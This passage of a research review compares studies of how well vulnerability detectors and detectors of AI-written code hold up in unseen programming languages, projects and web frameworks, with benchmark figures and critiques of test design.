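The combined detector clearly does more than flag every file. With an even split of safe and vulnerable files, 78.5% accuracy means its recall exceeds its false positive rate by 57 points, compared with 14 points for Chen and colleagues' best result on Java. Its F1 and accuracy together imply recall of about 69% and a false positive rate of about 12%.

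Those two estimates are uncertain because the reported scores don't quite fit an even split between vulnerable and non-vulnerable files. For training and testing on C++, the reported accuracy is 92.02% and the reported F1 is 0.911. If half of the files were vulnerable, that accuracy would require an F1 of at least 0.913. The Java and Python scores are also slightly inconsistent with an even split. The scores would fit if 45% of the test files were vulnerable, and the implied FPR in new languages would then be about 20%.

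### Training a model to reason first

The best score on an unseen language comes from VulnLLM-R (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out an analysis of the code before giving a verdict. Its developers trained it on labelled Python, C and C++ code, with no labelled Java, then tested it on 5,809 Java programs. It reached an F1 of 0.870, higher than much larger commercial models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

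The developers produced the training data by having two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, analyse each piece of code eight times. They kept only analyses that reached the right answer, and preferred the shortest. When all eight attempts failed, they had the models try again with a written hint for that kind of flaw, such as checking whether a file path can lead outside its intended folder. These hints yielded about 30% more usable data. The developers removed the hints before training, so the small model had to learn the analysis without them. A last round of training on summarised analyses taught it to write shorter ones.

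For comparison, they trained the same base model to give the answer directly, without any analysis. These are the F1 scores of the two versions, where "new flaws" are types of vulnerability absent from the training data:

| Version | Python, all | Python, new flaws | C, all | C, new flaws | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with reasoning | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| without reasoning | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |

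The version without reasoning scored higher on the full Python and C tests, which consist mostly of familiar types of flaw. It did worse on new flaws and in a new language. A team that tested only on familiar data would have concluded that reasoning made the detector worse. (The Python test has only 142 programs in total, so the scores for new flaws in Python rest on very few cases.)

Still, 0.870 is suspiciously high for Java, because the detector had no labelled Java examples and did much better there than in Python and C, which it was trained on. The Java test is probably easier. All of its programs come from the Java edition of Juliet, and the training data included Juliet's C and C++ programs. The developers removed comments and telltale names, and deleted items that shared a run of 20 or more tokens (words or symbols) between training and test. But both editions use the same kind of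 short artificial program, so the model had already seen similar programs in other languages.

The Python and C/C++ tests include code from real projects, which tends to be longer and messier. Nie and colleagues also tested on real Java projects, using a version of VulnLLM-R that can look up other functions as it works. But they first trained that version further on two Java projects, so it had already been trained on Java.

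### Why the results differ

The table below compares the main scores with the F1 for flagging everything in the same test.

| Detector | Training data | Test data | F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen, 3,100 samples | C/C++ (Juliet) | Java (OWASP) | 0.688 | 0.681 |
| the same model | C/C++ (Juliet) | Python (Flask programs) | 0.578 | 0.550 |
| Gajjar, combined detector, average | one of three languages | another of the three | 0.763 | 0.667 |
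| Nie and colleagues, VulnLLM-R | Python, C and C++ (several sources) | Java (Juliet) | 0.870 | 0.693 |

(The last comparison is rough. Nie and colleagues score whether a detector names the right type of flaw, and a program that flags everything would often name the wrong one.)

The results get better as the test gets closer to the training data. Chen and colleagues changed both the language and the benchmark. Gajjar changed the language but drew all three languages from overlapping sources. Three of the public collections cover all three languages, and the language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about a fifth of the files. If those models write flawed programs in a typical way, the flaws may look similar in Java and Python, which would make transfer easier. Nie and colleagues tested on the Java edition of a suite that had supplied part of their training data.

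The test doesn't explain the whole difference, because reasoning also affects the score. On the same Java test, VulnLLM-R's F1 was 0.727 without reasoning and 0.870 with it. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of the test, someone would have to run both VulnLLM-R and Chen and colleagues' models on both Java benchmarks.

Larger models do not always transfer better. Gajjar's 1.5-billion-parameter language model transferred better than Qwen3-8B. When Nie and colleagues repeated their training with a 32-billion-parameter model, F1 rose from 0.601 to 0.683 on C and C++ but stayed at about 0.85 on Java. The Java test may be too easy for the extra size to matter. Qwen's collapse shows what can go wrong when developers fine-tune a small model on narrow data. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the collapse doesn't show what the strongest current models can do.

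The "unseen" languages in these tests are widely used, so the models' general training will have included them. Nie and colleagues point out that their base model did poorly before they trained it further, so earlier exposure to Java wasn't enough by itself, though it may have been necessary. None of the three studies tested a rare language, which a model's general training would cover much less.

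All of these tests also contain a much higher share of vulnerable code than a real project would. In a new language, Gajjar's detector has an estimated recall of 69% to 77% and an estimated FPR of 12% to 20%. If 1 file in 100 were vulnerable, the detector would catch about 69 to 77 of the 100 vulnerable files in a set of 10,000 and raise roughly 1,200 to 2,000 false alarms. Only about one flag in 20 would be right, which is close to what Ladisa and colleagues found when they ran their package detectors on live uploads.

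### Training on seven languages at once

If the lack of labelled examples were the main obstacle, a detector trained on examples from every language should do well. Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, using 20,165 functions from real projects in C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python. For each security fix, they labelled the version before the fix as vulnerable and the version after it as safe. All seven languages were in the training data, so the study tested joint training rather than transfer.

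| Detector | Recall | FPR | F1 | Recall minus FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0.669 | 0 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 100% | 97.1% | 0.676 | 3 |
| CodeT5P, fine-tuned | 95.3% | 75.0% | 0.708 | 20 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, with examples in the prompt | 67.2% | 23.2% | 0.707 | 44 |

CodeBERT and CodeT5P are older and much smaller models for code. CodeT5P and GPT-4o are tied on F1, although CodeT5P flags three quarters of the safe functions and GPT-4o flags less than a quarter. CodeBERT flags nearly everything, as Qwen did, even though it was trained on labelled examples from all the languages in the test, so this failure can happen without a change of language.

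GPT-4o's accuracy was 72% overall, ranging from 66% on Python and JavaScript to 81% on Go. The amount of training data doesn't explain the order. JavaScript had the most training functions (4,374) but one of the lowest scores. GPT-4o scored 73% on C# with only 341 training functions, though C# had just 44 test functions, so each one changes the score by more than two percentage points. In Shu and colleagues' figures, CodeT5P did better than GPT-4o on JavaScript (71% against 66%), although they write that GPT-4o beat every other model in all seven languages.

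Without fine-tuning, the general language models were close to guessing. GPT-4o's accuracy was 50% with a plain prompt. In an earlier study on the same data, *A Preliminary Study of Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 52% for DeepSeek-R1 and 53% for QwQ-plus. Both are reasoning models, so a model that writes out its reasoning isn't necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two teacher models for VulnLLM-R, whose developers kept only DeepSeek-R1's correct analyses.

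For each test function, Shu and colleagues added the three most similar functions from the training data, with their labels, to the prompt. Without fine-tuning, these examples lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo to 36% and of DeepSeek-Coder to 39%. Both scores are oddly low, since guessing on about 2,000 functions would give a score much closer to 50%.

A possible explanation is that the most similar function was often the other version of the function being tested. The team split the functions at random within each language, so the vulnerable version could end up in the training data and the fixed version in the test set. A model that copied the label of the nearest example would then usually be wrong. A stronger model could compare the two versions and identify the fixed one, which might account for part of GPT-4o's jump from 59% to 72% when it got examples after fine-tuning. If this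 guess is right, the 72% is too high.

Vulnerability detection is also hard because the safe and vulnerable versions of a function may differ by a single line. Malicious packages seldom resemble a harmless package that closely, although Ladisa and colleagues' models missed some that did.

### Adding the surrounding code

Many of these detectors judge one function at a time, but a single function doesn't always contain enough information. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from libgit2, a C library for the version-control system Git. One function handles an empty message by setting a pointer to NULL, which means it points to nothing, and reporting success. This could be safe, but another function in a different file uses the pointer without checking it, which can crash the program. Reading only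 the first function isn't enough to find this flaw reliably.

Detectors may struggle across languages partly because they lack context. Lira and colleagues tested whether context helps four lower-cost commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini) detect known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python. Each model judged a function by itself, then with the functions it calls, then with the functions that call it.

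The extra code didn't reliably help, and sometimes it lowered recall. On the 237 functions where the comparison was possible, GPT-4.1 Mini's recall fell from 74% to 54% when it was also given the functions that each one calls. GPT-5 Mini's recall fell from 88% to 77% on 213 functions when it was also given the functions that call each one. The changes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were not statistically significant.

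The differences between languages were small. When given only the function, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 98% of the flaws in C and 95% in Python, and GPT-4.1 Mini caught 76% and 73%. The C++ sample had at most 18 functions, too few to compare.

These numbers look far better than any others in this section, but every function in the test was vulnerable. A program that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the test can't measure false alarms. A manual check of the explanations offers some reassurance that the models weren't flagging code blindly. In 93.6% of the cases checked for Claude Haiku 4.5, it named the right flaw, location and cause, and described how to exploit or repair the flaw. But these are published vulnerabilities, which may have been in the models' general training data, and a model that explains real flaws well can still invent flaws in safe code.

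Nie and colleagues found that commercial models can raise many false alarms on real projects. They tested the models on 3,347 functions from FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program written in C, with two known vulnerabilities among them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 functions, more than half, and o3 wrongly flagged 1,057. Newer models may be far more selective, but confirming that would require tests that include safe code in each language.

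## Can detectors of AI-written code handle unseen languages?

Detectors of AI-written code usually perform worse on languages missing from their training data, and new kinds of program seem to lower their performance even more. Much of the evidence comes from SemEval-2026 Task 13, a competition whose organisers kept five languages out of the training data. Fine-tuned models that scored above 0.99 on familiar code scored from 0.45 to 0.79 on the competition's test.

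The task is to identify who or what wrote the code, so these scores don't measure how much malicious code a detector would catch. But AI-written code is easy to produce in any language, so the organisers could hold out whole languages and still have 500,000 test snippets.

### A competition with held-out languages

Subtask A asks whether a person or a language model wrote a snippet. mbzuai-nlp's *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, the organisers' description of the task, divides the test into four conditions:

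| | Algorithmic code | Research and production code |
|---|---|---|
| C++, Python, Java | nothing new | new kind of program |
| Go, PHP, C#, C, JavaScript | new language | both new |

Algorithmic code here means short solutions to puzzles like those on LeetCode, a website for practising programming. All the training and validation code is algorithmic and in the three familiar languages, so it matches only the "nothing new" condition. Entrants could start from general pretrained models, but they could not add training data or use a detector that someone else had trained to identify AI-written code.

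The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned CodeBERT, had a macro F1 of 0.305 on the test. With a far larger model, Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, reached 0.789. These are their fine-tuned models:

| Model | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.991 | 0.450 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.994 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.996 | 0.789 |

The validation scores differ by 0.005 and the test scores by 0.339. A team that looked only at validation scores would have had little reason to choose a larger model than the 8-billion-parameter one, which was nearly useless on the test.

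The 0.789 is the team's best result, but their official entry used a less well-chosen version of the 32-billion-parameter model and scored 0.730. For comparison, Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, placed sixth of 81 teams with 0.737.

### How a detector can do worse than guessing

The baseline scored 0.305 on this test, below the 0.45 to 0.50 expected from a coin flip. A result in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026) may help explain why. The team's own fine-tuned CodeBERT caught 87.9% of the AI-written code in the test, but only 22.1% of the code it flagged was AI-written.

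Those two numbers also limit how much of the test code can be AI-written. For every 100 AI-written snippets, the detector flags about 88. At 22.1% precision, those 88 are part of roughly 398 flagged snippets, and the other 310 are human-written. The test must therefore contain at least 310 human-written snippets for every 100 AI-written ones, so at most 24% of it is AI-written, compared with 52% of the training data.

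With that balance, labelling every snippet "human" would give a macro F1 of at least 0.43. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 0.450, which is barely better.

The change in balance can't explain the drop by itself. On validation data, Qwen3-32B wrongly flagged 199 of 47,695 human-written snippets and missed 402 of 52,305 AI-written ones. If it had kept those error rates, it would still have scored about 0.99 on the test. The detectors made more errors on the test, and because most of the test code is human-written, the scores of those that flagged too much code fell sharply.

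Raising the detection threshold can undo some of this damage without further training. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose model. It scored 0.480 when it flagged every snippet whose estimated probability of being AI-written was above 50%, and 0.698 when it flagged only those at 100%. Four other models gained between 0.02 and 0.10 from the same change. Gemma could therefore still tell AI-written from human-written code fairly well, but its original threshold was too low.

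Adjusting the threshold requires knowing which way to move it. Skurla and colleagues tried a stricter one because it had helped them in an earlier competition on AI-written text. Other models err in the opposite direction. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-72B caught only 3.5% of the AI-written code in the validation data. Without labelled examples from the new setting, it's hard to tell which way a detector errs.

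(The label balance also casts doubt on the test score of 0.845 that Chauhan and Nur report. Their precision and recall imply a test set that is about half AI-written, and an accuracy of about 85%, where the paper prints 89%. That score may not be comparable with the others.)

### What helped

Python makes up 91% of the training data, so a detector can learn patterns that don't hold in other languages. Ispas and Nisioi found that AI-written code is longer than human-written code in Python, but shorter in C++ and Java. A detector could therefore learn that long code is probably AI-written, which would mislead it even in C++ and Java, the other two languages it was trained on.

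Berdichevsky and colleagues dealt with this by taking equal numbers of human-written and AI-written snippets from each language. The smallest of the six groups, human-written Java, has 9,225 snippets, so a balanced set can hold at most 6 × 9,225 = 55,350 of the 500,000, and they discarded nearly 90% of the data. They report that early trials without balancing did worse on the test, but they give no figures.

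They also kept the fine-tuning light. Their prompt asks whether the code is machine-generated and requires a one-digit answer. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to make the right digit more likely. They made a single pass through the data in small steps. Longer training consistently lowered test scores, and larger steps generally did too, even though both improved results on familiar code. This is probably because heavy fine-tuning overwrites some of the general knowledge that a model needs in a new language. Light fine-tuning wasn't enough for the 8-billion-parameter model, though, whose test score only went from 0.436 to 0.450.

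Ispas and Nisioi got their 0.737 from CodeBERT, the same small model as the 0.305 baseline. Much of their method relies on leave-one-language-out validation, which works like this:

1. Train on two of the three languages, for example Python and Java, and test on the third, C++.
2. Repeat until each language has been the missing one.
3. Pool the predictions for the missing languages and find the threshold that gives the best macro F1.

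This gives a threshold based on languages that were new to the model, without using any code from the test languages. The team averaged it with a second threshold, fitted to 1,000 training snippets that a simple classifier had misclassified. They also balanced the languages and sometimes deleted comments or import statements during training, to make the model depend less on them. But they didn't test these steps one at a time, so it isn't clear which produced the improvement.

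Leaving out one of the three training languages simulates a new language but not a new kind of program, because the training data for all three contains only algorithmic code.

*FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* describes a much simpler detector that did surprisingly well. It measures the share of lines that are comments and the share of words in those comments that are verbs. A decision tree that makes at most two checks on these numbers scored 0.656 on the test, and adding two hand-written rules raised the score to 0.674. The same team also trained classifiers on the internal representations of GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT, but their macro F1 fell from 0.982 on validation data to 0.251 on a 1,000-snippet development test.

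The comment features work across languages because comments have the same role in Go as in Python, but they are weak in every language. A closely related version scored about 0.65 on validation data, so its score had little room to fall on unseen languages.

One of the hand-written rules flags any snippet with a line containing only a language name, such as "python". About 5,000 training snippets have such a line, probably left over from the way chatbots format their answers. Adding this rule to a program that otherwise labels everything "human" raised macro F1 by 0.05. The rule helps on this dataset, but it can't detect AI-written code when somebody copies only the code.

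Specialising a model for code may matter less than one would expect. Gemma, a general-purpose model, beat all the code models that Skurla and colleagues tried. Kupfer, Hader and colleagues (*WWTC@UniA at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026) likewise found that the general-purpose ModernBERT did better than models built for code. This would make sense if many of the useful clues are in comments, which are mostly ordinary English.

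### A new language or a new kind of program?

The organisers kept the test labels private, so entrants couldn't calculate separate scores for the four conditions. The closest available results are Ispas and Nisioi's error rates on a labelled subset of the test. Their CodeBERT misclassified 20% of JavaScript snippets and 19% of C snippets, compared with 14% for C++ and Java.

The 14% error rate is more informative because C++ and Java were in the training data. Berdichevsky and colleagues' fine-tuned models got less than 1% of familiar validation code wrong. If Ispas and Nisioi's CodeBERT had a similar error rate on familiar code, most of its extra errors appeared without any change of language, and a new language added another five or six percentage points. The language matters more for some models, such as their CodeT5+, which got 38% of JavaScript wrong.

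An earlier dataset separates the two effects better. Orel, Azizov and Nakov (2025), in *CoDet-M4*, trained detectors on about 400,000 snippets of Python, Java and C++. The human-written code came mainly from LeetCode, the programming contest site Codeforces and the code-hosting site GitHub, and five language models wrote the rest. The team then tested new languages and new kinds of program separately. These are the macro F1 scores:

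| Model | Familiar code | New languages | New kinds of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.957 | 0.588 | 0.432 |
| CodeT5 | 0.984 | 0.715 | 0.582 |
| UniXcoder | 0.987 | 0.890 | 0.550 |

UniXcoder, another small model for code, scored about 10 points lower on new languages and 44 points lower on new kinds of program. The new kinds of program were loose code fragments from GitHub and short Python exercises for beginners from a set called MBPP. On MBPP, UniXcoder's recall averaged over human and AI code was 49.9%, about the same as if it had given every program the same label. It did far better on PHP functions than on these exercises, even though Python was one of its training languages.

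(Length is part of the problem here. The detectors had learned from whole functions and classes, and a three-line exercise gives them much less to work with.)

The model itself doesn't explain why UniXcoder still scored 0.89 in new languages when most SemEval entrants did much worse. Ispas and Nisioi also fine-tuned UniXcoder, and at 0.669 it was the weakest of their four pretrained models. CodeBERT was their strongest, but in CoDet-M4 it did far worse than UniXcoder. Neither model seems to transfer well in general.

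A better balance of training languages may have contributed, since CoDet-M4 has nearly equal amounts of Python and Java and slightly less C++. But balance alone can't be enough, because CodeBERT was trained on the same data and still fell to 0.588.

The most likely reason is that little besides the programming language changed. The new-language test again used LeetCode solutions and GitHub functions, and the AI-written code came from the same five language models. SemEval's test mixes new languages with research and production code. The choice of language models probably matters less. UniXcoder still detected 87% of 126 AI-written programs, most of them by models absent from the training data. That test had no human-written code, though, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

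Comments probably don't explain UniXcoder's result either, because Orel and colleagues removed them from the training data. Some other features of AI style must carry over between languages.

Scores also vary by language. UniXcoder scored 0.96 on PHP, 0.91 on C#, 0.90 on Go and 0.81 on JavaScript. Orel and colleagues suggest this is because Go resembles C++ and PHP resembles Python, while JavaScript allows too many styles. That explanation is hard to accept as stated, since PHP's braces and semicolons look more like C++ than Python. The ranking of languages also changes between detectors. C was one of the worse languages for Ispas and Nisioi's CodeBERT, but one of the better ones for Skurla and colleagues' Gemma on a different test set.

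Detectors have also done poorly in larger tests. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) collected 2 million examples in nine languages, with code from 77 language models, and found that detectors were still "far below practical usability", especially when the language or the kind of program changed.

### From authorship to harm

One example snippet in Berdichevsky and colleagues' paper is a three-line Python program that reads a word and prints it followed by its reverse. A person or a language model could easily write the same three lines. The program's behavior doesn't depend on who wrote it, so an authorship detector can rely only on style, and the author may be impossible to identify from code this short.

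Unlike authorship, harm depends on what the code does and what it is for. A program that sends someone's saved passwords to a stranger is stealing them whether it is written in Go or Python. A detector that had learned to recognise theft should therefore be able to use some of what it learned in a new language. Malicious code detection could in principle transfer better than authorship detection, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

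Counting comments is a reasonable way to detect AI-written code, but an attacker can add or delete comments without changing the attack. So if a malicious code detector did better in a new language because of its comment features, it would probably be relying on a shortcut.

For malicious code detection, the test design is safer to reuse than the features. A team with enough malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems could train on two registries and test on the third, rotating the held-out registry as Ispas and Nisioi did with languages. The CoDet-M4 results are a reason to hold out kinds of program separately too, because a detector could do well on unseen languages and still fail on short scripts in a language it was trained on.

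## Do detectors hold up in unfamiliar projects and frameworks?

Detectors often fail in unfamiliar projects, even when the programming language stays the same. One fine-tuned model classified C and C++ code from new projects correctly 51.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A new framework probably reduces accuracy too, but no published test seems to change only the framework.

These results again concern vulnerable code, not malicious code. A password stealer works much the same way in any web framework, so a new framework may matter less for that kind of attack. It matters more when the attack is a planted flaw, such as when someone quietly removes a permission check from a web application.

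### What a framework changes

The choice of web framework affects where a visitor's data enters the program, which calls are dangerous and which checks happen automatically.

Template rendering is an example of an automatic check. To greet visitors by name, a programmer writes a template, an HTML page with a gap marked `{{ name }}`, and the template system fills the gap. An attacker can enter JavaScript inside `<script>` tags as a name. Django, a Python web framework, replaces each `<` with `&lt;` before it fills the gap, so the browser displays the script as text instead of running it. If the programmer writes `{{ name|safe }}`, Django skips the replacement and the browser runs the script. This flaw is called cross-site scripting (XSS).

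Flask uses a template system called Jinja and turns on automatic HTML escaping for ordinary HTML templates. Jinja on its own leaves it off by default. The line `{{ name }}` is therefore safe in a Flask page but unsafe in a program that uses Jinja directly with its default settings. A detector that gets only the template can't distinguish the two cases.

Automatic replacement isn't always enough, because text that is harmless in the body of a page can be dangerous inside a script. *DjangoChecker* (2020) presents a tool that finds such flaws by running Django applications and parsing the HTML they produce.

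Dangerous calls also differ between frameworks. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, 2026) describes an XSS flaw in an application built with FastAPI, another Python framework. The application passed a visitor's input to `get_swagger_ui_html`, a FastAPI function that builds a web page. To find the flaw, a detector must identify this function as one that produces HTML. Ordinary libraries cause the same problem. Neither CodeQL nor Bandit, two popular rule-based tools, identifies `pymupdf4llm.to_markdown` as a function that reads a file, although people install that library millions of times a month.

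Wang and colleagues' tool, PySeType, uses a language model to infer what each value in the program means, such as "file path from user", and whether it is safe to use in the next call. This helps with unfamiliar calls, but the team still wrote separate rules for each framework to find where visitors' data enters the program. In Flask, the tool looks for functions marked `@app.route`. In Django, it has to read a separate list of web addresses, and the code that handles a request may be a method called `get` or `post` inside a class.

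Permission checks can be even harder to find. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists several forms these checks take. A function may compare the user with the owner of a record, or a database query may return only the user's own records. The check may also be an annotation above the function, or middleware (code that runs before the function does) registered in a different file.

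A permission check can also look correct but stop no one. Before deleting an access token, one business-intelligence platform checks whether the user may delete tokens belonging to that token's owner. But the program treats the user as the owner instead of looking up the real one, so everyone passes. When Yang and colleagues asked a language model whether the deletion was restricted, the model pointed to this check.

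The team also tested detectors on 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from 35 projects in five languages. The language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash received each function with its annotations, its registration and the functions it calls. It flagged the vulnerable version and passed the repaired one in 36.7% of pairs, averaged by project. When the same model ran inside two coding agents that could search the whole project, the rates were 79.6% and 74.3%. The agents also work in more steps, so access to more code may not be the only reason for the improvement.

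Lira and colleagues, by contrast, found that surrounding code didn't reliably help. But they chose the extra functions in advance, whereas an agent can search for the check it needs.

### One training application and four new ones

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested how well a detector trained on one web application works on others. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on code changes to Grimoire, a bookmark manager written in TypeScript. They then tested it, without further training, on Miniflux and FileBrowser (both in Go), BookStack (PHP) and Plausible (Elixir). Half of the code changes in the test introduce a flaw, and the other half are harmless.

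The score is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless changes that the detector passes:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

On the four new applications, the detector averaged 68.0% for path traversal, 64.7% for XSS and 61.7% for missing authorization. Its overall average was 64.8%, compared with 50% for guessing or flagging everything, so its recall exceeded its false positive rate by about 30 percentage points.

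Pahwa and colleagues explain the order by how each flaw appears in code. Path traversal ends in a file-opening call, which every language has. XSS depends on the template system, which varies between applications. Missing authorization is the absence of a check, so a detector has no dangerous call to recognise.

This explanation fits the template example, but the differences are only about three points each, and the type of flaw varies with the application. Path traversal dominates the FileBrowser test, and missing authorization dominates the Plausible test, so the low score for authorization could partly reflect the difficulty of Elixir.

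Adding six applications and five types of business-logic flaw to the training data helped most with missing authorization, where the score rose from 61.7% to 69.0%. The overall average rose only to 67.6%. It isn't clear whether the new applications or the new types of flaw made the difference.

The detector did far better on Grimoire itself, but not all of the gap comes from unfamiliarity. Pahwa and colleagues also tested models that they had not trained on any of the applications:

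| Model | Grimoire | Four new applications | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 61.4% | 55.9% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, untrained | 68.4% | 58.9% | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained on Grimoire | 87.0% | 64.8% | 22.2 |

The untrained models also did worse on the four new applications, so those tests are probably harder. That could account for between a quarter and just under half of the trained detector's 22-point drop. The rest of the drop suggests that much of what the detector learned from Grimoire applies only to Grimoire or similar applications, since it dropped only 1.6 points on new files within Grimoire.

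At a threshold that allowed 10% false alarms, the detector caught 84% of the flaws in Grimoire and 53% of those in the new applications. It still beat Claude Opus 4.8 on the new applications, so the training was useful, but a score from the training application would badly overstate how many flaws it catches elsewhere.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the framework. Pahwa and colleagues point out that the four new applications all differ from Grimoire in repository, framework and language. PySeType covers three Python frameworks, but Wang and colleagues' main results combine them. Chen and colleagues' Flask test, described earlier, changed both the language and the framework.

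*BaxBench* (2025) comes closest to a framework-only comparison, but it measures the security of AI-written code and does not test detectors. In this benchmark, language models write the server side of web applications in different frameworks. When the prompt included a general security reminder, the code injection rate was 28% in Django programs and 5% in Flask programs, although both are in Python. Path traversal rates were closer, at 29% and 23%. Moving a detector from Flask to Django would therefore change the mix of flaws in the code it checks, and its precision could change even if it recognised each type equally well in both.

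### New projects in the same language

A tool's false alarm rate can vary widely between projects. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested IRIS, which combines a language model with static analysis, on Java projects. None of IRIS's 11 path traversal warnings in Spark were false, compared with 74% of its 19 in DSpace and 69% of its 131 in OpenOLAT.

Fine-tuned models can lose much of their accuracy when tested on code from a different dataset. In *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on DiverseVul, a collection of C and C++ functions from many projects. The model's accuracy was 88.7% on held-out DiverseVul functions but 48.4% on Devign, a collection of functions from four C projects.

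Its F1 on Devign was 61.6%, slightly below the 62.7% it would have scored by flagging every function, because 1,246 of the 2,731 functions in that test are vulnerable. The accuracy and F1 together imply that the model flagged about 91% of the vulnerable functions and 87% of the safe ones. Dong and colleagues' own method, which adds AI-written comments during training, raised accuracy on Devign only to 49.1%.

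Devign and DiverseVul differ in more than the projects they cover. The average test function has about 53 non-empty lines in Devign and 16 in DiverseVul, and the people who built the collections may have labelled functions differently.

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) separated the effect of new projects more carefully. The researchers combined three existing collections into 8,065 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair made up of a vulnerable version and its repair. All the flaws concern memory or other resources. The researchers removed comments and duplicates, and kept both versions of each function together in either the training set or the test set.

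They divided the 845 test pairs into five groups:

- a random sample of pairs similar to the training data
- pairs whose type of repair also occurs in the training data
- pairs with a known type of flaw but a new type of repair
- pairs from projects that they had left out of training entirely, such as the database PostgreSQL
- pairs for vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, later than the training data

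They defined a "type of repair" by grouping the changed lines that had similar text. They filled the new-project group first, then took the later code from what remained, so no pair could count towards both.

On the whole test, a fine-tuned CodeBERT reached 61.4% accuracy and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached 62.7%, so both were weak overall. CodeBERT did worst on new projects, with 51.7% accuracy, compared with 57.4% on later code. Its recall was about the same in both groups, at 54% to 55%. The gap came from false alarms, since CodeBERT flagged 51% of the repaired functions from new projects and about 40% of those from later code.

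The paired results make the failure clearer. A pair counts as correct only if the model flags the vulnerable version and passes the repaired one. Flipping a coin for each version would get 25% of pairs right.

| Test group | Pairs (approximate) | Both versions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| similar to training data (first two groups) | 398 | 39.5% |
| new type of repair | 178 | 22.5% |
| later code | 121 | 19.8% |
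| new projects | 148 | 18.9% |

Ievtushenko and colleagues take the scores below 25% as a sign that the model systematically misjudges repairs. A simpler explanation is that it often can't tell the two versions apart and gives both the same verdict, which makes one right and one wrong. The accuracy and paired score for new projects imply that this happened in about 66% of pairs. The model got both versions right in 19% of pairs and both wrong in 15%, so when its verdicts differed, they were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

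On later code, the same calculation gives 20% with both right and only 5% with both wrong. There the model also failed to separate most pairs, but when it did separate them, it was usually right. New projects therefore seem to be a more serious problem than the passage of time, at least for this model. (The later code may include projects that the model had trained on, which would make it easier.)

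The test was also easier than real use in one respect. The team cut any function longer than 1,500 characters down to the lines that the repair changed and up to eight lines around them, but in real use there is no repair yet to show which lines to keep.

### Can a detector recognise unfamiliar code?

Users can't rely on Qwen2.5-Coder's confidence to tell when code is unlike the training data and errors are more likely. As code became less familiar, the model's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 53.9%, but its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78.

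Ievtushenko and colleagues tried a distance score instead. It works like this:

1. Pass the code through CodeBERT and take the list of numbers that represents it at the third of the model's 12 layers.
2. Rescale the numbers so that a few features that vary a lot, such as naming style, don't drown out the others. This step is called whitening.
3. Compare the list with those of all the training examples, find the most similar one, and subtract the similarity from 1.

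The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If (4, 3) were the closest training example to (3, 4), the distance would be 0.04. If the closest were (4, −3), the cosine would be 0 and the distance 1.

The team used AUROC to measure how well the score identifies unfamiliar code. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar item scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The distance score's AUROC averaged 0.739 across new repairs, new projects and later code, but that was the best result from a search over many layers and settings. The average for whitened representations was 0.613. The best version used CodeBERT before it was fine-tuned on vulnerabilities.

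The fine-tuned CodeBERT was much more accurate on functions close to its training data. The team sorted the test functions by distance from that data and divided them into ten equal groups. Accuracy fell from 83.4% in the nearest group to 47.9% in the farthest, and the false positive rate on repaired functions rose from 16.7% to 63.1%. Some of the high accuracy in the nearest group may come from near-copies of training functions, since the team describes removing only exact duplicates.

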